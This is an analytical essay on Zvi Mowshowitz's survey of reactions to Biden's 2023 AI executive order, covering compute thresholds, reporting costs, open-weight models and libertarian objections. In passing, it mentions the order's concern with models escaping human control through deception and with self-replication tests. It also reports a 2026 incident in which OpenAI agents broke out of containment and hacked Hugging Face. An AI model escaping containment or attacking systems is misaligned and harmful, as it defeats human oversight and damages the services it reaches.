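# Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of reactions to Biden's executive order on AI

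## What did the order require, and what did Mowshowitz set out to survey?

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can use only powers the president already has, and a later president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did with this one on 20 January 2025. Most of the order's nearly 20,000 words assigned work to federal agencies, but a few paragraphs required private companies to tell the government about the largest AI models they were training and the largest data centers they owned.

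Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer who follows AI closely, published two long posts about the order that week. *On the Executive Order* goes through the text section by section and gives his opinion on nearly every part. *Reactions to the Executive Order*, the survey, collects what other people wrote and answers them. The first post seems to date from 1 November 2023, since he says he spent Halloween, "yesterday", on the reading. The survey came out at almost the same time, since his news roundup for that week, *AI 36 in the Background*, links to both posts.

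Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and worked at the trading firm Jane Street before he turned to writing about AI. On the information page of his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, he promises about five posts a week, including a long AI update, and lists catastrophic and existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control) among his regular subjects. He takes that risk very seriously. In an early 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he said that people who share his view of the danger should refuse jobs that push forward the most capable models. He also said he would be very happy if every developer paused, though he put the chance of a pause within six months at practically nothing. On most other subjects he wants less government, and he founded a think tank,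 Balsa Research, that campaigns against US restrictions on shipping and housing. He usually sides with critics of regulation but makes an exception for frontier AI, and his verdicts on the order closely follow that pattern.

### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, mattered most to AI developers. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and is useful in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's three examples are helping non-experts make chemical,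 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards meant to keep users from these abilities.

Such a company had to describe its current and planned training, including how it protected the work against sophisticated attackers. It had to report who owned and held the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone with a copy can run, and how it guarded them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to share whatever results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence real or virtual events. Section 4.2 did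 not require anyone to run these tests.

Owners of large computing clusters had to report only each cluster's existence, location and computing power. Biden required all these reports under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents emergency powers over industry.

Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies with foreign customers. A provider would have to report any foreigner who used its machines to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. It would also have to make sure that foreign resellers of its services checked the identity of foreign customers and kept records of their addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. Mowshowitz summed this up as extending identity checks to any foreigner who wants a cloud account, but the order calls for checks only on accounts that foreigners open through foreign resellers. These requirements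 did not bind cloud companies when Biden signed the order, because the regulations still had to be drafted.

### The thresholds

Section 4.2 left Commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough to require reporting, and to keep the definition up to date. It also set interim thresholds. A developer had to report a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps on a computer), or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data center, were connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

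The figure for models is a total and the figure for clusters is a rate, which confused people at once. One critic in the survey equated 10^26 operations with "0.1 exaflops", and a reader who commented under the post by Mowshowitz pointed out that the conversion was off by a factor of a billion. The two figures do fit together, however. A cluster exactly at its threshold would reach the threshold for models in

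10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days. One of the people whom Mowshowitz quotes, George Mathew, made this calculation and added that the same cluster could train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, in 52 minutes. Both results assume that the machines run at their theoretical maximum. Real training runs fall well short of it; at 40 percent of the maximum, the 12 days become 29.

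Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies the governance of computing power, told Mowshowitz that a cluster would need roughly 50,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, to reach the threshold, or half that number under a more generous way of counting a chip's speed. Heim knew of no public information about any cluster of 50,000. Another commenter, Nabeel Qureshi, thought that several large technology companies already had clusters above the threshold. There was more agreement about the threshold for models. Soumith Chintala, one of the creators of the programming library PyTorch, said it was about two orders of magnitude above the computation needed to train a model of 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens (word fragments). The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives 8.4 × 10^23 operations for that model, so the threshold was about 120 times larger.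 Mowshowitz thought that probably no existing model exceeded the threshold, though GPT-4 might, and he expected the next generation to exceed it.

Mowshowitz judged the thresholds well chosen, partly for political reasons. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that 10^26 was far too high for a reporting requirement, since reporting would be a small burden on companies and the government would learn a lot. Mowshowitz answered that a rule reaching beyond the major labs from the first day would have caused a bad reaction, and that the administration would have been hard to persuade. His answer supports the number as a starting point but leaves open whether models become dangerous at that level. People in his survey disagreed about whether training compute measures danger at all.

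He also worried a little about the definition of a dual-use foundation model. He read "tens of billions" of parameters as 20 billion or more, and wondered how many 19-billion-parameter models would now appear. Developers have less room to avoid the rules this way than he suggested, because the interim rule applies to "any model" above the compute threshold, whatever its size.

### The rest of the order, and what it left out

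The remaining sections mostly assign agencies tasks with deadlines. NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines for testing models. The Department of Energy was to build tools for checking whether a model's outputs could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Other agencies were to work on screening orders for synthetic DNA, labeling AI-made content, visas for skilled immigrants, discrimination in housing and hiring, AI's effects on workers, and the government's own use of AI. Commerce was to ask for opinions on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

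Mowshowitz described nearly all of this as agencies writing reports, followed by other agencies writing more reports. He is right about most of it. But in section 4.3 of the Federal Register text, Biden also told agencies with authority over critical infrastructure, once security guidelines for AI were ready, to "take steps for the Federal Government to mandate such guidelines". That is an instruction to start making binding rules, which Mowshowitz's summary of the section omits.

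The order's omissions are just as important for understanding the later arguments. It did not require a license to train or release a model, create new liability for harm a model might do, or ban training runs of any size. Developers did not have to disclose their training data, and nobody in the private sector had to watermark AI-made content. Section 4.2 gave the government information but no power to act on it. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Mowshowitz said that Meta could comply by writing down that it was training a giant model and would give it to everyone to see what happened.

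Others read the order similarly. A lawyer writing for the law firm Foley was struck by "just how little there is there" and compared the order to a study group forming a committee. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector.

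### Mowshowitz's own verdict

Mowshowitz was happy with the order overall, though he had two complaints. He thought the reporting rule was its most important part and found most of the rest harmless or mildly useful. He particularly praised the immigration provisions and the work on DNA synthesis.

Mowshowitz objected to the order's use of the Defense Production Act, which he wished presidents would stop invoking. He also objected to its definition of AI, which he called the big mistake. The order defined AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". He asked whether a system that generates its own objectives would fall outside this definition, and whether an automated toilet flusher would fall under it. He had GPT-4 write an alternative and preferred the result. The fault lies partly with Congress, because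 Biden's drafters took the wording from the US Code, in a chapter that Counsel Stack, a legal website, lists as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The definition also did less damage than "big mistake" implies, at least for developers, since the reporting duties depended on the much narrower definition of a dual-use foundation model. Mowshowitz thought that definition was mostly excellent.

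He then explained who should be glad that the order existed and who should be sad. In his view, people should be glad if they want the government to regulate AI within the next few years or if they fear existential risk from frontier models. They should be sad if they have no such fear and want no regulation, or none for many years. The order contained almost no immediate restrictions, so people who had expected and hoped for them should be disappointed, and people who had expected and dreaded them should be relieved.

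The test is useful because it depends almost entirely on what a person expects the government to do next, and hardly at all on what the order did in 2023. Mowshowitz called the order a prelude to possible action and granted that rules tend to grow. He also mentioned the opposite danger, that people would mistake the order for real action and so fail to take any. By his own test, then, an opponent of AI regulation was right to dislike the order. In the survey, he objects instead to how strongly such opponents reacted and to what they believed the text contained.

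### How he made the survey

Mowshowitz wrote that, for completeness and fairness, he had included everyone who came to his attention through his normal channels during those days. The survey includes many Twitter posts and a few articles from outlets such as *Forbes* and the libertarian magazine *Reason*. He put the calmer responses before the alarmed ones and replied to most as he went.

Some of the people he quotes had read only the White House fact sheet, a short summary of the order that leaves out the compute thresholds. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thought after reading the fact sheet that the administration had paid little attention to the issues that mattered, but he changed his mind when he saw the full text.

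Mowshowitz's main finding was that people worried about severe AI risks reacted more calmly than the unworried. He called the worried group's reaction "measured" and described it as cautious optimism. He found the unworried group's reaction sometimes measured but often not, and suggested "unhinged" as a fair word for much of it.

A collection like this is good evidence that certain arguments were circulating within two days of the signing, and of who was making them. It can't show how common they were, because angry posts spread further on Twitter than indifferent ones. Mowshowitz was also judging the tone of people whose basic premise he rejects, while he shares the premise of the worried side. The camps were less uniform than the headline suggests, since several of the calm people he quoted were skeptical of regulation, including an employee of the image-generation company Midjourney who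 had no objection to the thresholds. A smaller problem is that the quotations may not be exact. In the notes on his newsletter, Mowshowitz explains that he trims and reformats quoted text, usually without marking the changes, that he can't check every fact, and that readers should go to the original where it matters.

The survey's larger gap is the people it left out. Mowshowitz's sources in 2023 were technology founders, AI researchers, economists and policy writers. Law professors who study labor, privacy and competition hardly appear, though *Seven Reactions to Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, by Newman, Dubal and colleagues, is a roundup devoted to such scholars. New America's *Public Interest Technologists React to Executive Order on AI* (2023) presented the views of specialists in civil rights and public-interest technology on 16 November, two weeks after his survey.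 Many of these scholars and specialists care most about the sections on discrimination, work and privacy, which Mowshowitz had dismissed as all talk.

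## How did safety advocates and the AI industry respond?

Most of the safety advocates in the survey approved of the order and wanted the government to go further. Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research center and sat on OpenAI's board, posted a thread welcoming many of its provisions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, called the fact sheet a good start that did not go far enough, which Mowshowitz thought was exactly right from Marcus's point of view. Both Toner and Marcus were responding to the fact sheet, so we can infer little about the compute thresholds from their approval.

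Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, was "pleasantly surprised" that Biden had kept the thresholds in the order. Vivek Chilukuri, a technology policy specialist, liked the order but doubted that agencies could carry it out, because they were acutely short of AI experts, whom private companies already struggled to hire.

Katie Link, who worked on biology and medicine at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, supported tighter security for synthetic DNA. But she feared that the order would hurt biological research and open science, and she doubted that its guidelines on open models would do much against bioweapons. She thought the hardest step in making such a weapon was the laboratory work, which is slow, expensive and unpredictable. Mowshowitz answered that a project unable to afford the extra precautions was not very valuable, and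 asked what harm would come from requiring Google to register the next version of AlphaFold, its model for predicting protein structures.

That answer deals with cost and leaves out Link's doubt about the benefit. It also assumes that only firms like Google would have to report, but the threshold for biological models was only 10^23 operations. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of the speed implied by the survey's figure of 50,000 chips for the cluster threshold, 10^23 operations take about 35,000 chip-hours and cost about $70,000, which a small biotechnology startup could afford.

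Damek Davis, a mathematician, asked why safety organizations were not demanding that companies reveal their training data. He argued that nobody can develop safe AI without knowing what a model learned from. Mowshowitz agreed that the order did not require this and could not remember it telling any agency even to consider it. He called such transparency nice to have and predicted that a requirement would enrage the industry. He did not say whether he agreed with Davis that safety depends on it.

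### Statements from companies and trade groups

The survey quotes founders and engineers but no official statement from a leading lab. The large companies that commented were mostly polite. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the order "another critical step forward" in the governance of AI, and Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said Google looked forward to working constructively with agencies. NetChoice, a trade group whose members included Google, Amazon and Meta, was much more hostile and called the order a "red tape wishlist".

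A few days after the signing, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a letter to Biden in defense of open-source AI. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed it. They objected that the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model was too broad and would cover small companies and open-source developers. The definition's size threshold, tens of billions of parameters, was not very large even in 2023. But the interim rule used a compute threshold, which no open-weight model had come near.

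The large companies' praise for the order is weak evidence that it was good policy. They had little to lose from a reporting rule, and a firm that wanted regulation to burden its rivals would also have praised it.

### Should the government regulate models or their uses?

Hammond argued for a compute threshold because it is hard to predict what a model will be able to do. New abilities emerge as models grow, and a general model has many uses, so a regulator cannot write a rule for each one in advance. A threshold would apply only to the few labs that might build something extraordinary. Hammond called this "the light-touch approach" and noted that, according to one forecast, the threshold might not affect anyone until after 2025.

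David Vorick, a programmer, argued that operations are a good proxy for capability because performance and computing power are closely correlated, though he said that could change. He misread the thresholds, giving 10^23 as a limit for integer arithmetic when it applied to biological models. Mowshowitz agreed with Hammond and said he knew of no viable alternative to compute for judging which systems might be dangerous.

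Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, and Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, wanted regulation to apply to specific uses of AI, such as medicine and driving. Both warned that small devices would eventually match today's supercomputers. Ng argued that as computing became cheaper, small companies without compliance departments would also cross the order's reporting threshold. He expected the reporting rules to become more burdensome too. Ng granted that the order was not yet stifling startups or open source, but he saw it as a step in that direction.

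Fan added that a threshold misses dangerous small systems. Someone could take an object detector, train a classifier to recognize ethnicity and mount a gun on a robot dog. The system would need fewer than 100 million parameters and a tiny fraction of a language model's training compute.

Mowshowitz gave three main replies:

- A sufficiently capable model is dangerous whatever its developer intends it for, because the technology implies its applications.
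- Nobody can police the uses of an open-weight model, since people will modify it and do whatever it allows.
- Policing uses would require more surveillance than policing training, because someone would have to check every command given to every general model.

He also pointed out that most of the order, outside section 4.2, did concern applications.

The reply about open weights is the most convincing of these because it doesn't depend on a risk of human extinction. Once a model is on thousands of private computers, its developer can't withdraw it or see what users ask of it. The law can punish misuse afterwards, as it does with fraud, but that is a poor remedy for an engineered epidemic. The surveillance argument is weaker against what Ng and Fan proposed, because a regulator can test a medical device or a self-driving car before a company sells it, without reading anyone's commands. Mowshowitz's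 objection applies to private misuse, which rules for medicine and driving would barely affect.

Fan's robot dog example shows that a compute threshold can't be the only rule. But it isn't a reason to drop the threshold, because a government can require reports on giant models and also ban armed robots.

Application-layer regulation has another gap, which became visible in 2026. OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face before anyone had used them in a hospital or a car, so a rule on products would not have covered them. California's law on frontier AI developers did not cover the incident either. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

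### Did the threshold catch the right models?

To check the pocket-watch comparison, suppose a phone performs 10^13 operations per second. It would need more than 300,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. To get there in a month, it would have to be about four million times faster, which takes 22 doublings, or 44 years if speed doubles every two years. Suhail, founder of the image-generation company Playground AI, predicted that an iPhone would one day have as much computing power as Microsoft's entire cloud. He may be right, but a regulator would have decades to raise the threshold.

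Ng's warning about small companies is more serious because they can rent machines. Under the same assumptions as before, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. If that price halved every two years, a startup with $5 million to spend could have crossed a fixed threshold in a little under eight years, around 2031.

Mowshowitz granted that a fixed threshold would cover more and more models. But he warned that raising it might not be safe, because better algorithms and data would let developers get more capability from the same 10^26 operations. The government might even have to lower the threshold. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after three years a model trained with 10^26 operations would match one that had once needed 27 times as many.

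Evidence from Anthropic in December 2026 strongly supports him. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published figures on how its models had improved, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations across initial training on text and later stages, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world when they came out. If the order's interim threshold had still applied, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its new models.

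The threshold might still have caught some models, since the figures come from one company and "most" leaves room for exceptions. On LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. He was replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which called the disclosure bad news for any international agreement that relied on monitoring computing power. If frontier models need less computation, a developer can train one on a cluster too small to be monitored. The order's second threshold, for computing clusters, had the same weakness. A cluster a tenth of the reportable size, running at 40 percent of its maximum, could complete 3 × 10^25 operations in about three months.

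One trader in the survey, Agustin Lebron, expected that the order would lead developers to try to get more out of a limited amount of computation and would speed up AI overall. Mowshowitz could not see why a reporting rule would change anyone's behavior. Efficiency did improve, but developers had good commercial reasons to pursue it, and the order was no longer in force for most of the period.

By late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that labs set common limits based on another measure of capability, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed it as a good candidate for one such metric. He also quoted an employee of METR, a group that tests AI models, who considered it much better than compute alone because so much of the progress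 was coming from efficiency gains.

Kaplan (2026) was more doubtful in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on perplexity could therefore miss much of what makes a model capable. A developer can at least count compute across every stage and estimate it before starting.

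Lowering the compute threshold would bring back Ng's problem. In October 2026 David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked a draft federal bill that set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 operations. He said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks has a point, because a training run of that size costs about $7 million on the assumptions used above.

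Sacks had weaker support for his claim that leading models used about 10^27 operations, reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Two days after that article, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had usually been too high. If most of the year's Claude models used under 10^26 operations, only a limit far below Sacks's figure would cover them. Ng and Mowshowitz were both right about the threshold's future. Any threshold low enough to keep up with better algorithms will also cover smaller companies, and the 2023 debate offered no solution to that problem.

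### Was reporting really cheap?

Mowshowitz repeatedly said that the reports would cost almost nothing compared with the training they described. He said the developer of an obviously safe system would only need to write down the number of operations, the data center and the standard tests it had run, and he asked whether anyone could point to a hard part. The Midjourney employee agreed that for a firm spending $50 million on one training run, "a single report is nothing".

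In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have turned the order's reporting requirement into a quarterly survey with follow-up questions. The department expected no more than 15 companies to qualify and estimated the total burden at about 5,000 hours a year, or roughly 333 hours per company. At $200 an hour, each company would spend about $67,000 a year, or about 0.1% of the cost of a $70 million training run.

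His claim holds for the companies the rule was meant to cover, though two weeks of work every quarter is more than the quick note he described. The same paperwork would be a much greater burden for a startup training a $70,000 biological model. The estimate also covers only the reporting, not the cost of any safety requirements a later government might add.

### Openness and the fear of a ban

The critics who worried most about open-weight models disagreed with two prominent defenders of openness, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor sorted policies that might affect open AI into six groups and found provisions from five of them in the order. The order left out licensing, which would have threatened openness most because a developer who needs permission to release a model can't simply post it online.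 They judged the order good for openness on balance and observed that the reporting threshold was well above any open project so far.

Narayanan and Kapoor particularly liked the order's work on defending likely points of attack, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA. They did not believe that anyone could keep capable AI away from bad actors, so they wanted society to prepare for its misuse. Mowshowitz was happy to strengthen those defenses, but he could not see how things would end well if bad actors got unrestricted access to the most advanced models. Although he agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about what was in the order, they wanted more government support for open developers in the future, and he hoped for less.

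Bindu Reddy, chief executive of the AI company Abacus.AI, called the order "a bit ridiculous". She asked how anyone could determine whether a model posed a serious risk to national security, and complained about compulsory watermarks and tests that models would have to pass. Her question was reasonable, but the interim threshold gave developers a number to go by. The order did not require private companies to add watermarks or to have their models pass tests.

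When Reddy asked whether every modified version of an open model would need to pass the tests, Mowshowitz described the system he would like to see. Under that system, the original test would cover light modifications, up to perhaps 1 percent of the original training compute. If no open model above a certain level could pass, developers could not release such models, and Hugging Face would break the law by hosting one. "That's the whole point," he wrote. A LessWrong reader gave a more accurate answer for 2023 than his, saying that Hugging Face could presumably report that it had done no tests.

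A critic named Varun went further, saying the order was "essentially banning" fully open models with more than 10 billion parameters because developers had to describe how they protected the weights. This is wrong, since a requirement to describe security measures does not oblige anyone to have them. Mowshowitz replied that a developer could comply by sending an email saying it had posted the weights on a file-sharing network.

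Varun was also the critic whose conversion of the threshold was off by a factor of a billion. The prefix exa means 10^18, so the correct figure is

10^26 ÷ 10^18 = 10^8 exaFLOP,

or 100 million. His figure of 0.1 exaFLOP is only 10^17 operations, which a single H100 could perform in under a minute. Anyone who believed that number would naturally think that the order covered almost everybody. Varun went on to imagine the government demanding the location of a home computer in Florida that was helping to search for extraterrestrial life. Mowshowitz said that he did not much care, but there was a better reply available. A reportable cluster had to be in one data center with very fast connections, which excludes a network of volunteers' home computers.

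Varun called the order a "remarkable regulatory capture exercise", meaning that large firms had shaped it to burden their rivals. But only large companies had to report, and Reddy thought the order was, if anything, bad for OpenAI. The accusation is stronger against the draft bill of 2026, which had a lower threshold and was, according to Sacks, written by Anthropic.

Even critics who badly misread the order had reason to fear a ban, because some of its supporters wanted one later. Right after correcting Varun, Mowshowitz said openly that he would favor a future ban on open models that needed to be kept secure, because "if something needs to be secure then you cannot simply give it away". This position follows from his view of the danger.

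In July 2026 the Trump administration, which had revoked the Biden order 18 months earlier, considered banning or limiting open-weight models in response to alarm about Chinese models. Mike Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, reported that Nvidia had organized an open letter against the idea, and that OpenAI and Google signed it after first staying out, while Anthropic did not.

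## Why did accelerationists and libertarians see a threat to freedom?

Mowshowitz joked on Twitter that his reward for reading 20,000 words of requests for reports was to watch other people denounce them as government overreach. Some of the best replies came from critics who did not dispute his reading but thought that bad regulation usually begins with a request for reports.

### The ratchet argument

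Nabeel Qureshi answered that regulations usually start out reasonable and that the worry is a "one-way ratchet". His example was the institutional review board, a committee that must approve research on human subjects. Congress required these boards in 1974, after the press exposed a government study that had left Black men with syphilis untreated. Researchers have since complained that the boards delay harmless surveys for months.

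Shea Levy, another critic, suggested thinking for five minutes about how "a petty power-luster" might expand this kind of bureaucracy, and added that Mowshowitz already knew this. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, wrote sarcastically that of course a law can't be that burdensome if it only requires bureaucrats to prepare reports.

The obvious precedent is the National Environmental Policy Act, which Mowshowitz mentions in the survey. Since 1970 it has made federal agencies describe the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Early statements could be a few pages long, but later ones often ran to hundreds of pages and took years. The act is better evidence for the ratchet than review boards are because, like the order, it began as a demand for paperwork.

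But those statements grew largely because opponents of a project could sue over whatever an agency had left out. Biden's order ended with standard language saying that it gave no one a right to enforce it in court, so its reports did not face that pressure. Such requirements are also occasionally scaled back. In June 2023, five months before the order, Congress set page limits and deadlines for environmental statements, though this took more than fifty years.

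Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, argued that the order's reach would grow even without ambitious bureaucrats. Computing power grows exponentially, so a fixed threshold means "the government regulating private individuals' computing at an exponential rate". Eli Tyre, who worries about extinction, agreed with Graham and wished there were better options. Although that prospect is decades away for personal devices, Mowshowitz acknowledged in reply that the order did lay groundwork for regulating computing power. He said that, with no alternative in sight, the only thing left was "talking price".

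A reader of the survey pointed out that even a weak order gave officials a vocabulary for later rules. A city can easily pass a new fire rule for restaurants if its laws already define a restaurant and its inspectors have a list of them. In the same way, once the government has defined model weights and computing thresholds, it can attach new duties to them. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about the government's list of large models. They thought the list might lead to licensing or liability, but might also serve purposes more compatible with openness.

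International Policy Digest's *Biden's AI Executive Order Will Actually Decrease Regulation in the Long Run* argued, by contrast, that officials with better information and more expertise would end up regulating less. That could happen, since ignorant governments tend to write clumsy rules after an accident. But expertise also makes it easier to write more rules, so I would not put much weight on the prediction.

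### How much does Mowshowitz concede?

Mowshowitz called himself "unusually sympathetic" to the ratchet argument and said that rules that grow this way are strangling much of civilization. He accepted that someone can reasonably oppose a rule that does good as written if they expect it to grow into a harmful one. But he made his usual exception for AI, and he complained that the critics' only alternative was to do nothing indefinitely.

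The complaint that none of them had proposed any rules is unfair to several of them. Ng, Fan and Suhail Doshi, the founder of Playground AI, wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Mowshowitz thinks such rules would not stop a dangerous model, but that is a different objection.

Mowshowitz's exception for AI also has a gap, because the risk of extinction may be a reason to accept regulation but is no reason to expect AI rules to grow more sensibly than other rules. Someone who believes both that regulation ratchets up and that AI could cause extinction should expect wasteful rules and still want them, because waste is better than extinction. Mowshowitz was more optimistic, describing a future of expanded and unnecessary requirements as "a possible world" that he did not expect. A reader answered, "It's a guarantee," and Mowshowitz's own account of regulation in other fields mostly supports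 the reader.

In his reply to Ng, Mowshowitz wrote that as AI advances, the government will need to impose costly safety requirements or outright prohibitions, and that "the ability to interfere with AI capabilities is the point". When Varun complained that the order treated large models as guilty until proven innocent, Mowshowitz said that it did not, but that he hoped the law would in a few years.

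The critics said the order was a first step toward restrictions, and Mowshowitz agreed and was glad. They still disagreed about whether the restrictions would be worth having. But his agreement weakens the reply he used most often, that the order only required reports.

Nikolas Guggenberger, a law professor who contributed to the roundup by Newman and colleagues, explained that the two sides could not settle this by rereading the text because the same policy is prudent or reckless depending on the kind of risk AI poses. If AI poses an existential risk, as nuclear technology does, the government should limit access to it and keep dangerous knowledge secret. If AI could not cause a catastrophe but is likely to make abuses of power worse, society should spread it widely, because concentration is the danger.

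### The market libertarians

Most of the think-tank critics cared about innovation and economic growth. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned of "death by a thousand cuts". He set out how it would happen in the R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, published on the day of the signing:

- Agencies could gradually turn voluntary guidance, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks, into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime", especially while Congress did nothing.
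- The Federal Trade Commission could use its broad powers over unfair and deceptive practices to make itself the country's AI regulator.
- The government could use its purchasing power to dictate how contractors develop AI.

Thierer welcomed the immigration provisions and did not object to agencies using NIST's framework as guidance. He wanted flexible governance based on what systems do, not how developers build them. Mowshowitz credited him for careful wording but disliked his scorn for worries about existential risk, which Thierer traced to "dystopian science fiction". Mowshowitz then asked whether Thierer's argument amounted to opposing all regulation and even government reports, which it did not.

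Thierer's point about voluntary guidance was stronger than Mowshowitz allowed. In the White House's (2023) collection of favorable reactions, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu praised Biden for building NIST's framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. Section 4.3 told agencies to start making those guidelines mandatory, so Biden had ordered the shift from voluntary to mandatory that Thierer feared, at least for infrastructure such as power grids.

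Geoffrey Manne, a scholar of law and economics, lamented a "relentless effort to regulate away our superpowers", by which he meant America's culture of entrepreneurship. Truth on the Market's *The Biden Executive Order on AI* (2023) criticized the administration for pressing ahead without carefully weighing the costs and benefits of regulation.

Ronald Bailey wrote the libertarian magazine Reason's main article on the order, *Biden Issues 'A.I. Red Tape Wishlist'*. He called the order "federal central planning" because it relied on the Defense Production Act. He worried more that safety testing would come to resemble the Food and Drug Administration's slow approval of new medicines. He also expected the reporting rules to drive out smaller competitors, though they applied only above a threshold that no small company was near. Mowshowitz was glad that someone had objected to the use of the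 act, but thought Reason struggled to name the great harms.

Bailey's fear of drug-style approval had some basis. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, suggested such a system, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and met resistance from the industry and from others in the White House. But Trump had revoked Biden's order by then, so Hassett's idea was not an expansion of Biden's rules.

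James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, attacked the order in *Forbes* as "Ready! Fire! Aim!" regulation. He compared it to the 2005 renewable fuels program, through which Congress increased the ethanol content of gasoline. Mowshowitz answered that the order was all "Ready! Aim!" and no fire. Mowshowitz is right about the comparison, because the fuel program imposed quotas on an industry, while the order mostly requested information.

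Broughel had better arguments than the slogan. In the opening of his column, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute reprinted as *Biden's New AI Executive Order Is Regulation Run Amok*, he objected that the order offered no evidence that computing power was the right measure of risk. He doubted that a 1950 law about wartime production allowed the president to demand companies' data. He also warned that firms might test their models less if they had to share the results. Mowshowitz had worried about this too, but thought the rule might also encourage testing, because a company with no tests to report would look bad. The effect probably depends on whether a company would be more embarrassed to report no tests or alarming results, and nobody in the survey had evidence on that.

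### Does a predictable objection carry any information?

Mowshowitz had one reply to this whole group. If people react the same way to every proposed action, with the same generic reasoning, he wrote, their reaction "isn't information". A little probability theory shows what he meant. After hearing an objection, a listener should update like this:

new odds that the rule is bad = old odds × P(objection | bad rule) ÷ P(objection | good rule)

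If a critic objects to every rule, both probabilities equal 1, and the odds stay where they were.

A writer at Econlib declared that the order would harm Americans "because restricting free markets never works", and anyone who believes that could condemn the order without reading it. But a predictable objection can still be right. Readers can check Thierer's claim about voluntary guidance against the order's text, and what he says about other regulations doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

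The think tanks were also less uniform than the reply assumes. When Trump signed his own order on advanced AI in June 2026, Wayne Crews praised him for rejecting formal licensing but saw hints of a growing government role, in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* described the order's aims as reasonable but criticized Trump for leaving too much to the agencies, as Biden had. These critics predictably object to agency discretion, but they do distinguish between a license and a voluntary review.

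### The civil libertarians

Other critics worried about surveillance and free speech. Jeff Garzik, an early Bitcoin developer, called the order "another cog" in a machine of automated surveillance and control, and accused Biden of ruling by "executive fiat". Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* expanded on that complaint, arguing that such orders circumvent the democratic process and are based on what the government can regulate rather than what it should.

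Garzik compared the order to the encryption controls of the early 1990s, when American companies could freely export only encryption with keys of up to 40 bits. This encryption was weak because a network of ordinary workstations could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys within hours. He predicted the same division for AI, with no limits for the government's corporate friends and "lesser models" for everyone else.

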